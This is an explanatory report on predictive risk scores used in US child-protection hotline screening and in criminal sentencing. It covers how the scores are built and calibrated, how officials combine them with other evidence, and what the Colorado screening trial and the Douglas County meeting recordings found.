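# Risk scores in child protection and criminal sentencing: whether they need explaining, and how officials act on them without reasons

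## What risk scores are, and what explaining one can mean

A risk score is a number or category that predicts a stated future event. A formula computes it from recorded facts about a person or family. Some US child-protection agencies use risk scores to help choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Courts and probation services in many high-income countries use them to estimate how likely a convicted person is to offend again. The hotline worker, caseworker, probation officer or judge who receives a score often does not learn why it is high or low.

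On weekday mornings in one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers review the reports that have reached the child-protection hotline since their last meeting. One reads out the caller's account, another looks up the family's history, and a third types notes. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, observed Colorado teams spending five to ten minutes on each case, with only a minute or two of discussion before the decision. Suppose the supervisor opens the scoring tool and sees a score of 17 out of 20. According to Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, who ran a trial of the Colorado tool, the workers knew what kinds of records the score was based on and what event it predicted. They were not told why a particular child scored 17 rather than 6, but they still had to decide whether to send an investigator or close the report.

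### From old records to a number

Developers build a risk tool from past cases whose outcomes they know. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the tool that hotline workers use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its developers took reports about children from April 2010 to July 2014, kept the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated, and attached 451 facts to each, such as the child's age, the number of earlier reports and the months a parent had spent in the county jail. They then recorded whether the child had gone into out-of-home care within two years, which is the outcome the tool predicts.

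A fitting procedure searches for the weights on these facts that best predict the outcome. The Allegheny team used LASSO, which sets the weights of unhelpful facts to zero, and this left 126 facts in the formula. The team fitted the formula on 70% of the records and tested it on the other 30%, because a formula nearly always looks more accurate on the records used to fit it. When building the first version, the team had allowed siblings to be split between the two sets, and it later conceded that this mistake had inflated the tool's reported accuracy.

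An invented scale with four facts shows the arithmetic:

| Recorded fact | Points | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each earlier report in the past year | 2 | 4 (two reports) | 0 |
| Child under one year old | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Parent in jail in the past year | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Child in foster care before | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 7 | 7 |

Two families can both get a risk score of 7 for different reasons. Family A has a baby and two recent reports. Family B has a nine-year-old who has been in foster care and a father who spent part of the year in jail. An official who sees only the score cannot tell these families apart.

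The builders can turn points into a probability by looking up how often past families with 7 points lost a child to foster care. A regression tool like Colorado's uses a smooth curve instead. On the invented scale, let the probability be 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −5 + 0.45 × points. This gives 0.7% at 0 points, 14% at 7 points and 49% at 11 points, so the first seven points add about 13 percentage points of risk and the next four add 35.

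Many tools then report a band instead of the probability. The builders of the Allegheny tool ranked all the child records by predicted probability and cut the ranking into twenty bands of 5% each. A 17 on such a scale means that roughly 80% of past cases ranked lower and 15% ranked higher, not that anything has a 17-in-20 chance of happening. The Colorado screen did display the predicted chance of removal, in a bottom corner. It was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20, so a 17 lies somewhere between 14% and 48%. Grimon and Mills found that the teams knew the chance did not rise evenly with the score but seemed to discuss only the 1–20 number.

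### Calibration, ranking and individual errors

A tool is calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. Suppose it gives each of 100 children a 14% chance of removal. If courts later remove about 14 of them, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If courts remove 28, the true risk was double the predicted risk. Calibration alone doesn't show that a tool is useful, because one that gave every child the county's average rate would be calibrated on average but wouldn't help anyone choose between cases.

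Ranking is measured separately, usually by the AUC, which is the chance that a tool ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose that two children who later went into foster care had scores of 17 and 9, and that four who stayed home had scores of 4, 8, 12 and 14. Pairing each child who went into care with each who stayed home gives eight pairs. The 17 is higher than all four of the scores in the second group and the 9 is higher than two, so the tool orders six of the eight pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.75. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

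The invented 0.75 is close to what the better real tools achieve. The Colorado and Allegheny tools both reach about 0.76. For criminal sentencing, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies of eleven common tools and found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies by independent researchers. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, so a judge who reads a percentage off most of these tools has little published evidence that it is right. Both studies concerned Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences, and in one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the researchers observed.

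Even a model that ranks people fairly well makes many individual errors, because the scores of people with and without the outcome overlap. Allegheny County flags a referral as "high-risk" when at least one child scores above 17 and at least one is aged 16 or younger. In the test data for the model with the AUC of 0.76, 47.6% of flagged referrals ended with a child in out-of-home care within two years, so just over half did not. The flag also missed 46% of the referrals that did end that way.

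A predicted 14% chance of removal is not wrong just because the child stays home, since 86 in 100 such children would be expected to. Errors arise when a screening team or a judge has to turn the probability into a yes or a no. Fazel and colleagues note that an inaccurate tool can mean a longer time in custody for a defendant. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained a model on parenting-questionnaire scores to predict whether children would return to their parents. It was right 86.4% of the time overall but identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not go home. When most children go home, a model can be right most of the time by predicting that nearly all of them will.

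### A stand-in for harm

A perfectly calibrated tool can still predict the wrong outcome. Databases don't directly record a child's risk of maltreatment, as Moon and colleagues point out, so developers train tools to predict something that databases do record. According to Grimon and Mills, the Colorado developers chose foster-care placement because it is among the more reliable signs of severe concern in an agency's files, even though officials have some discretion over it. The first Allegheny version also predicted whether a screened-out child would be reported again. The developers dropped that outcome partly because custody disputes can lead to repeated calls.

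Public descriptions of risk scores tend not to distinguish the outcome a tool was trained to predict from the harm it is meant to help prevent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the builders trained the tool to predict removal from home.

Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that a tool of this kind may forecast what the agency will do rather than what will happen to the child, and they checked their scores against hospital records. The odds of an injury visit after a high-risk referral were 1.73 times the odds after other referrals, which suggests that the score reflects more than the agency's own habits. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for non-Black children (1.89). The team also used cancer as a placebo, reasoning that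 a maltreatment score should not predict it. The result was inconclusive for all children together (1.23), but for non-Black children it was 1.68, with a confidence interval well above 1, so the check is less reassuring than the team's summary suggests.

Past decisions also distort the stand-in. A family with many warning signs may be investigated, get help, and keep its child. The records then show a good outcome, and a tool fitted to them will rate such families as low-risk. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, call this decision dependency. In their notation, a screener wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome Y for a child with recorded facts X if the agency does not intervene. A tool fitted naively to all past cases estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever officials happened to do. One remedy is to fit the formula only to cases without the intervention.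 This works if the recorded facts capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, a demanding condition for an administrative database. Allegheny's builders fitted the second version of their tool only to investigated referrals, so its score estimates the chance of removal after an investigation, not what happens to a child whose report the county closes without one.

Criminal justice has the same problem. In the studies Fazel and colleagues reviewed, reoffending meant a new arrest, a charge, a conviction or a return to prison, depending on the study. All of these depend on police and courts as well as on the person, so someone who reoffends without getting caught is recorded as not having reoffended.

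### Where the scores enter

A US child-protection case usually begins with a call from a teacher, a doctor, a police officer or a relative. Hotline staff take down the allegation and look up existing records. An official then either screens the report in for investigation or screens it out, which closes it. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post on the federal statistics, gives 4.365 million referrals for fiscal year 2024, of which agencies screened in 47.1%. An investigator visits the families in the screened-in reports. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *How the Child Welfare System Works*, if the agency concludes that it needs a court's authority to keep a child safe, it starts a court case, and the court can order a temporary placement before holding a hearing on whether maltreatment occurred.

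In Colorado and Allegheny County, the score is used at the screening step, and the tool does not show it to investigators. Other agencies use scores differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* evaluates a tool in Northampton County that gives scores to the supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Automated scores remain uncommon. Most US agencies rely on forms that workers fill in by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) that favours automated scores. In August 2026, ACF awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for three-year pilots, some of them for sorting hotline calls, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*.

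Risk scores can be used at more stages of a criminal case. After a charge, a judge decides whether to grant bail, which lets the accused stay free until trial, and on what terms. After a conviction, a probation officer may write a pre-sentence report, which advises the judge on the person's history and prospects and can include a risk score. The judge then passes sentence, and in some systems a parole board later decides on early release. Fazel and colleagues note that scores can affect the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the sentence, and restrictions such as electronic tagging. Many of the samples in their review consisted of people already on probation or parole, so a judge who reads a score before sentencing may be relying on a tool that was tested on people at a later stage of the process.

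### What people mean by an explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of a risk score may want any of three things. An explanation of the tool describes its inputs, the outcome it predicts, its formula and its tested accuracy, and is the same for every family. An explanation of the score shows why a particular family got its number, as the columns of the invented table do for Families A and B. The reasons for the decision are the official's own justification, and they may not mention the score at all. In Allegheny, supervisors can override the high-risk default by screening out a report that the county's rule would send for investigation, but they must write down why. Their written reasons justify the override but may not explain how the family got its score.

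Workers notice the difference between understanding the tool and understanding how it reached a particular score. One of the Colorado teams told Zytek and colleagues that it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately, and added, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

An explanation of a score also depends on the point of comparison. In the invented table, two earlier reports add four points to Family A's total. If the average family on the hotline has three reports, the same two reports put Family A two points below average. Both statements are correct, but the reports appear to raise the risk in the first and lower it in the second. Zytek and colleagues designed an interface that compares with the average, and in their example two past referrals lower a child's score. Neither kind of explanation identifies a cause, so the facts that change the score may not be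 the ones that endanger the child.

Officials, affected people, and courts or auditors need different kinds of explanation. An official deciding a case needs to know what the score already includes, and a general account of the tool is enough for that. The Colorado score does not include the current allegation, but the second Allegheny version does, so a worker who also weighs the seriousness of the call adds new information in Colorado and partly repeats old information in Allegheny. A parent or defendant has more use for the details of their own score, because they can challenge a wrong entry in a jail record only if they know that it counted. Many parents never ask for these details. Grimon and Mills report that families whose cases the Colorado teams screened out often did not know that anyone had reported them. Courts and auditors look across cases to check whether the tool is lawful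 and whether it works equally well for different groups. The Allegheny AUC, for instance, was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

### Why the reasons are missing

Sometimes the formula is secret. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that figured in a well-known Wisconsin sentencing case. Developers can choose to publish their formulas, and some do. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* describes OxRec, a reoffending tool used in the Dutch probation service, whose developers published every coefficient and the final formula.

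A model can also be too complex to follow even when its formula is available. The Allegheny team tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, and a related method with 1,000 trees. No supervisor could trace how either model produced a score of 17. The two models performed about as well as the weighted sum, with AUCs of 0.763 and 0.758 against its 0.760. The team kept the weighted sum because it was easier to run and debug.

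In the last case, the model is simple but the screen shows only the number. Anyone with the weights could work out which facts contributed most to a Colorado or Allegheny score, much as in the invented table, but the official at the meeting is not given those contributions. Allegheny publishes its list of weighted facts and offers the weights on request, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged in a 2024 research summary that screeners in one interview study did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. The Colorado model is also partly secret, because an agreement between the designers and the county keeps the list of facts retained after fitting confidential.

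A secret formula can be disclosed, while a complex one needs a simpler model or an approximate explanation. If the formula is just a weighted sum but officials see only the final number, they need a different screen and perhaps an hour of training. Whether any of these remedies is worth the trouble depends on who, if anyone, needs an explanation, and on what an official can do with a score that comes without one.

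## How to combine a score with other evidence

In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, a score of 20 meant a 48% chance of foster-care placement within two years, and a 15 meant 14%. Douglas County, also in Colorado, used a tool from the same research centre with the same 1–20 scale, but a 20 there meant 35%, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). A worker who moved from one county to the other and assumed that a 20 still meant the same risk would be wrong by 13 percentage points.

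The numbers differ because the scale only ranks children relative to one another, and the level of risk in the top band depends on the families, officials and records involved.

| | Trial county | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Foster-care placement within two years | Out-of-home placement within two years |
| Chance at a score of 20 | 48% | 35% |
| Chance at low scores | Under 0.5% at a score of 1 | Under 5% at scores below 9 |
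| Facts available to the model | Several hundred, mostly on past contact with child protection | 460, from child-welfare and public-benefit records |
| Training cases | About 500,000, from the county and other parts of Colorado | Denver-area cases, excluding Douglas County |
| One thing it leaves out | The current allegation | Parents' criminal-justice records |
| Where the screen shows the chance | A bottom corner | A graph of the rate at every score |

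An official can use a score without knowing why it is high, but needs to know what the tool predicts, how often that outcome occurs at each score, and which facts the formula includes and leaves out. It also helps to know whose risk the score describes. The trial county's screen gave most prominence to the highest score among the children on a report, so the score being discussed could belong to only one of three siblings.

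### Working out the new risk

Suppose a child in the trial county has a score of 15, and a teacher has called the hotline with a worrying account that the formula does not include. How far should an official adjust the 14% to reflect the teacher's account?

How much a piece of evidence should change the risk depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the outcome will occur divided by its probability if the outcome will not. Imagine 1,000 children with a score of 15, of whom 140 will go into foster care and 860 will not. Suppose teachers make a particular kind of report about 60% of the first group (84 children) and 20% of the second (172 children), a likelihood ratio of 3. Among the 256 children with such a report, the risk is 84/256, or 33%, compared with 14% for all 1,000.

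Odds give the same result without the imaginary children. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

- Starting odds: 0.14/0.86 = 0.163
- New odds: 0.163 × 3 = 0.488
- New probability: 0.488/1.488 = 33%

Reassuring evidence has a ratio below 1. Suppose another child has a score of 20, and the team learns that the adult behind most of the earlier reports has moved out. If the ratio for this news is 1/3, the odds fall from 0.48/0.52 = 0.923 to 0.308, and the risk falls from 48% to about 24%. This child is now at lower risk than the child with a score of 15. In Douglas County, where a score of 20 corresponds to a 35% risk, the same news would lower the risk to about 15%.

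The law sometimes determines whether to investigate, regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills report that the county trained its workers with two examples of this. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history and a high score should not be investigated if the new allegation does not legally amount to abuse or neglect.

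### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose that the worker with the score of 15 learns nothing new from the caller but finds two earlier investigations in the family's file. Among all children reported to the hotline, such a history might well have a likelihood ratio of 3. But the score already includes the history, which is part of why the child has a 15 and not a 9, so the estimate should stay near 14%. A worker who multiplies the odds by 3 counts the history twice and gets 33%, more than double the right figure.

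On the invented scale in the previous section, Family B had 7 points, which meant a 14% risk. Five of those points came from an earlier stay in foster care. Without them, the family would have had 2 points and a risk under 2%. A worker who reads about the stay in the file and raises the 14% estimate because of it mistakenly counts the stay twice.

So it is important to know a tool's inputs, even without seeing their weights. The Allegheny formula had access to a parent's months in the county jail, while the Douglas tool used no criminal-justice records on parents. A parent's time in jail is therefore mostly old information in Allegheny and at least partly new in Douglas. In the trial county, a neighbour who repeats last month's complaint adds less information than a doctor who reports a new injury, because the tool already counts past allegations.

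Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a medical example that shows how large the error from counting the same evidence twice can be. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags. If the second flag only repeats the first because both came from the same test result, the probability is still 6.5%.

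Their general model describes a person and a tool that each draw on a pool of small, equally informative pieces of evidence. The overlap is the share of the tool's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is, and their only mistake is to treat the two as independent. When overlap is low, the tool still improves the person's estimates. When it is intermediate, a strong tool improves them and a weak one makes them worse. When it is high, the tool makes them worse. The formulas imply that the tool can worsen the estimates only if the person already has more than half of its evidence.

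In the Colorado trial, workers could look up nearly everything in the formula, so the information behind the score overlapped almost completely with the information available to them. But a team with five to ten minutes for a case cannot keep several hundred facts in mind and weight them correctly. The more important overlap is between the information behind the score and what the workers had actually taken in, and nobody measured that.

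People may also fail to adjust the weight they give a score from case to case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that they average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they hold valuable information of their own. A worker with this habit would give the score the same weight after a decisive phone call as after a vague one. People can also lose much of the score's useful information when they combine it with their own judgment. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, people's unaided decisions about 15%, and the decisions people made with the AI's help only 30%.

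### Why the ratio is hard to know

The likelihood ratio for a new fact has to hold among cases with the same score. A ratio from the whole population can mislead, even when the tool's formula doesn't include that fact. If parents with criminal records also tend to have long child-welfare histories, a tool that includes only the histories already partly accounts for the criminal records. An arrest might then triple the odds among all families but only double them among families with a score of 15.

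Officials rarely know these ratios. To estimate one, an agency would need to record how often a given allegation occurred among children with a score of 15 who later went into care, and how often among those who did not. Officials can estimate a ratio roughly from experience, but the result depends heavily on their estimate. With a ratio of 1.5, the risk in the example rises from 14% to 20%, and with a ratio of 6 it rises to 49%. New facts can also overlap. If a teacher and a doctor report the same bruise, multiplying the odds by 3 for each report counts the bruise twice and gives a risk of 59%.

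I don't expect a screening team to do this sum at a meeting, and the arithmetic isn't really meant for that.

It works better as a rough check on whether a fact is new, whether it raises or lowers the risk, and whether it could plausibly move a 14% risk past the point where an investigation is worthwhile.

Decision dependency also affects the starting figure, so the 14% is not the risk if the agency closes the report. In simulated data from Coston, Mishler and colleagues' *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), 40% of cases had the bad outcome without an intervention and 4% had it with one. Because just over half the cases received the intervention, the recorded rate was 17%, less than half the risk of doing nothing.

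The same team then used over 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline to build two research models that predicted whether someone would report the child again within six months. They fitted one to all the calls and the other only to calls the county had screened out. With half of all calls screened in, the first model would have screened in just over 50% of the cases that ended in out-of-home placement, and the second 73%. As with any model fitted only to cases without the intervention, the second model's advantage holds only if the records are complete enough, which nobody can test.

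### High risk and high benefit

Even when a risk estimate is correct, an investigation may not reduce the risk. Coston and colleagues distinguish the riskiest cases from the most responsive ones, where intervening changes the outcome most. In the previous section's notation, risk is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without an intervention. Benefit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected difference the intervention makes. Y should be harm to the child, not placement, because an investigation can itself make placement more likely.

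An investigation can prevent more harm to a child with a lower score. For example, one child might have a score of 20, an open case and a caseworker who already visits every week. Another investigation would cut that child's chance of serious injury from 10% to 9%. A second child might have a score of 15 and no contact with the agency. An investigation would cut this child's chance from 5% to 2%, which is three times the reduction even though the initial risk is half as high.

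Cases like the first child's are not rare. Grimon and Mills report that many high-scoring children in the trial county already had open cases, and that within the previous year the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. They suggest that the teams considered how much another visit was likely to help, although they infer this from the pattern of results and did not observe it directly.

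Coston and colleagues defend the focus on risk in child protection because an agency must respond wherever there is significant suspicion that a child is in danger. That is a good reason to visit an endangered child even if the family seems hard to help. But an agency that cannot visit everyone also needs some idea of how much a visit would help when it chooses among uncertain cases, and a risk score does not provide that.

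### When a calibrated score is enough

If an official decides on the score alone, calibration is enough, and the best rule is to investigate reports that score above some cut-off and close those below it. But officials are supposed to add their own judgment, and then calibration may not be enough. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this for yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no outcomes in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that a rational official who would investigate a report would still investigate it if the score were higher or the official were more worried.

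The table gives an invented example of how such an official can go wrong. It lists the true risk for each combination of the tool's estimate and the worker's own view.

| | Tool gives 20% | Tool gives 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Worker is not worried | 20% | 10% |
| Worker is worried | 20% | 70% |

If workers are worried about half the children in each column, the tool is perfectly calibrated, since the columns average 20% and 40%. The workers' judgment is also informative, since the risk averages 45% when they are worried and 15% when they are not. Yet among the children they are not worried about, those with the higher score have the lower risk. This could happen if high scores come mainly from old family history, and workers are not worried about a high-scoring child only when they have learned that the old problem is over. When the score is low, they may not be worried simply because they know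 very little.

Suppose an investigation is worthwhile above a 15% risk. The best rule would then investigate the unworried worker's 20% case and close the 40% case, which no consistent official would do. The theorem shows that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which the score is perfectly calibrated, the official's confidence rises with the true risk, and every consistent rule does worse than the best rule. It does not show how common they are in child protection or anywhere else.

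Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy is a property they call alignment. A score is perfectly aligned with an official's confidence if the true risk never falls when both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. Some consistent rule for combining the two is then optimal. Developers can get close to alignment by calibrating the score separately for cases that officials rate as low, medium or high risk, but they would have to collect those ratings before showing officials the score.

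There is little evidence so far that this improves decisions. Across four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and recognising cities in photographs, people with AI advice did better than the AI alone only in the task with the fewest violations of alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that comparing different tasks does not show that better alignment would improve decisions within any one of them.

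Alignment should also make a score easier to learn from experience. With 20 scores and three levels of worry, an official has 60 combinations to learn about. Under perfect alignment, the official only has to find three cut-offs, one for each level of worry. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that the losses from learning then no longer grow with the number of possible scores. They assume that the official sees the true outcome after every decision. But for hotline workers, the outcome can take two years to appear, and the agency usually hears no more about a family it has screened out unless someone calls again.

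### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value information by how much it improves decisions. Their method can be applied to the 1,000 children with a score of 15 by giving an official one point for investigating a child who will go into care, none for investigating any other child, and 0.2 for closing a report, which saves a worker's time. An official with only the score does best to close all the reports, which earns 200 points, compared with 140 for investigating every child. An official who also knows which 256 children teachers reported does best to investigate those children and close the other 744 cases, which earns about 233 points. The teachers' reports are therefore worth about 33 points per 1,000 children. A reminder of family history that the score already includes is worth nothing, because it changes no decision.

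Their first proposition applies the same reasoning to explanations. An ideal decision-maker has the facts of a case and the tool's prediction, knows how both relate to the outcome, and always chooses the best action. An explanation computed from those facts and that prediction does not improve this person's expected performance, because it contains no information they lack.

Real officials are not like this, and Guo and colleagues describe several ways an explanation could help them. It can save them from searching a long file for what matters. It can let them compare the tool's reasons with their own understanding and judge whether the prediction is sound. It may also draw their attention to information that only they have.

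Family B from the invented scale illustrates the last of these. Two of its seven points came from the father's time in jail. Suppose the caller mentions that he has since left the state. An official needs to know about those two points, not just the total, to see that this news might bear on the score. The formula would give a family without them a risk of about 6%. That figure is only a hint, because a family whose father was in jail and then left is not the same as one that never had those points.

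An explanation of a score is of little use to someone who lacks the basic facts about the tool. Guo and colleagues consider a person who doesn't know how the case facts or the predictions relate to the outcome. This person can't judge the prediction or the explanation, and would first need more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. A worker in Douglas County who learned that old reports had raised a child's score to 20, but not that a 20 meant a 35% risk, would still not know how worried to be.

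## Colorado: child-protection teams given a score without reasons

In November 2020, the large Colorado county whose morning meetings opened this report began a randomised trial of its risk score. The tool displayed each child's score for some families and nothing for others, and the teams were given no reasons for any score. Grimon and Mills, who designed the trial, analysed data on 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports over 17 months.

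A computer assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The teams knew about the trial and followed the same routine for everyone. After someone read out the caller's account, one worker opened the tool, and the note-taker wrote down the scores or "No Score". The team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision. The notes record a score for 73% of the children whose scores were available. Teams probably looked at scores more often than that, since they could view one and forget to write it down.

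### Injuries and other signs of harm

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have, to measure what happened to the children. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with abuse or neglect. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can lead to overdue medical care.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, score hidden | Estimated change when teams could see the score | p-value |
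|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 21% fall in injury admissions has a 90% confidence interval of about 2% to 39%.

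The evidence is stronger when the six counts are combined. Grimon and Mills put each count on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not. The improvement was greatest among the worst cases. In the group with hidden scores, 1.5% of children were in the top 1% of the whole sample for harm, compared with about 0.6% in the group with visible scores. But that top 1% is only about 47 of the 4,681 children, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

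Grimon and Mills didn't register the index before the trial either, only the six outcomes it combines. There are several reasonable ways to combine them, so a p-value just under 0.05 is less convincing than it would be for a single measure chosen beforehand. They tried four alternatives. Three gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.051. The fourth, a plain count of visits with at least one of the six problems, gave a 13% fall with a p-value of 0.10. They reasonably argue that this count is a poor measure because it almost duplicates the count of high-priority admissions, but it is also the measure that most people would think of first. The estimates all point towards less harm, so a benefit seems likely, but it could be much smaller than 21%.

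The random assignment also went wrong twice. The tool's designers, Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, supplied the assignments along with the scores. In the first five months, their software overwrote some families' original assignments. After a repair in March 2021, the software began to assign siblings separately if the family had no mother on record, and it showed the scores if any of them was assigned to "show". Three siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the hidden group instead of one in two.

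Grimon and Mills left out 238 children whose assignments the software had overwritten, and they adjusted for the number of siblings. Another 80 children had scores that changed from hidden to visible partway through the study. If those 80 are treated in the way least favourable to the tool, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 (p = 0.10). The two groups looked alike on recorded characteristics, including earlier hospital visits, so the faults probably did not produce the result. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the tool's developers, though their study belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead.

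### Different children, but no more investigations

Teams that could see the scores did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Teams sent investigators to about 30% of children, and seeing the scores made no detectable difference to the total. Whether or not they saw the scores, teams were about as likely to investigate a child with a score of 20 as a child with a much lower score. An earlier draft of the paper reported that teams who could see the scores became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills later traced this to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool, and removed those children from the sample.

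The score seems instead to have changed which children the teams screened in at every level of risk. Random assignment made the two groups of families equally risky on average before the teams made any decisions. If screened-out children then did better in one group, the teams must have screened out safer cases in that group. Screened-out children had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams could see scores, although the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children screened in by teams with scores, compared with 6% for teams without them. The tool did not show investigators the scores, so a high score is unlikely to have made them look harder for injuries.

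In this county, the score seems to have been more useful as something for teams to discuss than it would have been as an instruction. Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the tool's favour, that closing a case the teams had investigated would never have harmed the child. Even so, the rule kept children no safer than teams who could see the score and were free to ignore it. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

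### The finding on Black children

Only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the scores investigated roughly 69% of Black children and 27% of others, according to the main regression table in Grimon and Mills. (Their text gives a larger gap, of 60 percentage points.) Teams that could see the scores investigated about 32% of Black children and 30% of others. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

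This would be an important result if it held up, but it rests on very few children. Some subgroups have as few as 23, and siblings usually share a decision, so the number of separate decisions is even smaller. The analysis the researchers registered in advance used the full 1–20 scale instead of splitting the children at the median, and it gives a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance. Race is also missing from the records for 29% of the children, and the main analysis treats all of them as not Black.

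The estimates for harm are even less certain. The gap in the harm index between Black and other children was 62% smaller when teams could see the scores, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in gaps across race, ethnicity, sex and income taken together. That result came from an error in how a statistical command handled the data, and the corrected figures are not significant. A county with many more Black families would have to repeat the trial before anyone could rely on the finding about the racial gap.

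### What the teams wrote in their notes

Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped by changing what the teams focused on. Without it, a team has to dig through old records and decide how worrying they are. The score summarizes that history immediately, so the team can spend its time on facts the formula lacks, such as the new allegation, who has custody now, or whether a parent has recently stopped drinking.

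They tested this with the notes that teams typed during their discussions. When a score was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% (p = 0.059), and the share with words about time rose from 65% to 69% (p = 0.039). They also trained a model to predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had access to a score. Its AUC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so the topics did differ, but only slightly.

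These word counts are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The list of words about time includes "new", "current" and "now", which suggest attention to fresh facts, but also "prior", "past" and "previous", which refer to the kind of history that the formula already contains. A rise in the whole list could therefore mean that teams spent more time on old information. The words about siblings can also be explained by the tool's format. It listed a separate score for every child, and a note-taker with three scores to record has more reason to write "older child".

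Better evidence that the score freed up attention for difficult cases comes from which children benefited. About half the children had notes with some sign of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and nearly all the reduction in harm occurred among them. Nearly all of it also occurred among children whose cases were discussed for at least 15 minutes. But we would expect the same pattern from almost any useful aid, because these children had more hospital visits to begin with and so more room to improve.

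A simpler possibility is that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded the team to take the family's history seriously. Grimon and Mills say they cannot rule this out, but they report a partial check. For 11% of the children assigned to have visible scores, the team tried to open the score and the tool failed to display it. These children did no better than those whose scores were hidden, which suggests that trying to view the score was not enough. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the main trial.

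### Guessing the score in Douglas County

Eiermann and colleagues had a more direct record than notes, which leave out most of what people say. Douglas County videotaped 52 screening meetings soon after it introduced the tool. Research assistants transcribed the discussions of 207 referrals from the 41 recordings that the county saved properly. None of the researchers had helped to develop the tool.

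Only some of the 207 referrals went to teams with access to the score. Eiermann and colleagues call these "a subset" and don't give the number, a serious omission because the number is needed to work out how often a score changed a decision. Even teams with access sometimes had no score, because the tool ran once a day at the close of business and referrals that arrived after 5 pm never got one. The teams still speculated about what those scores would have been.

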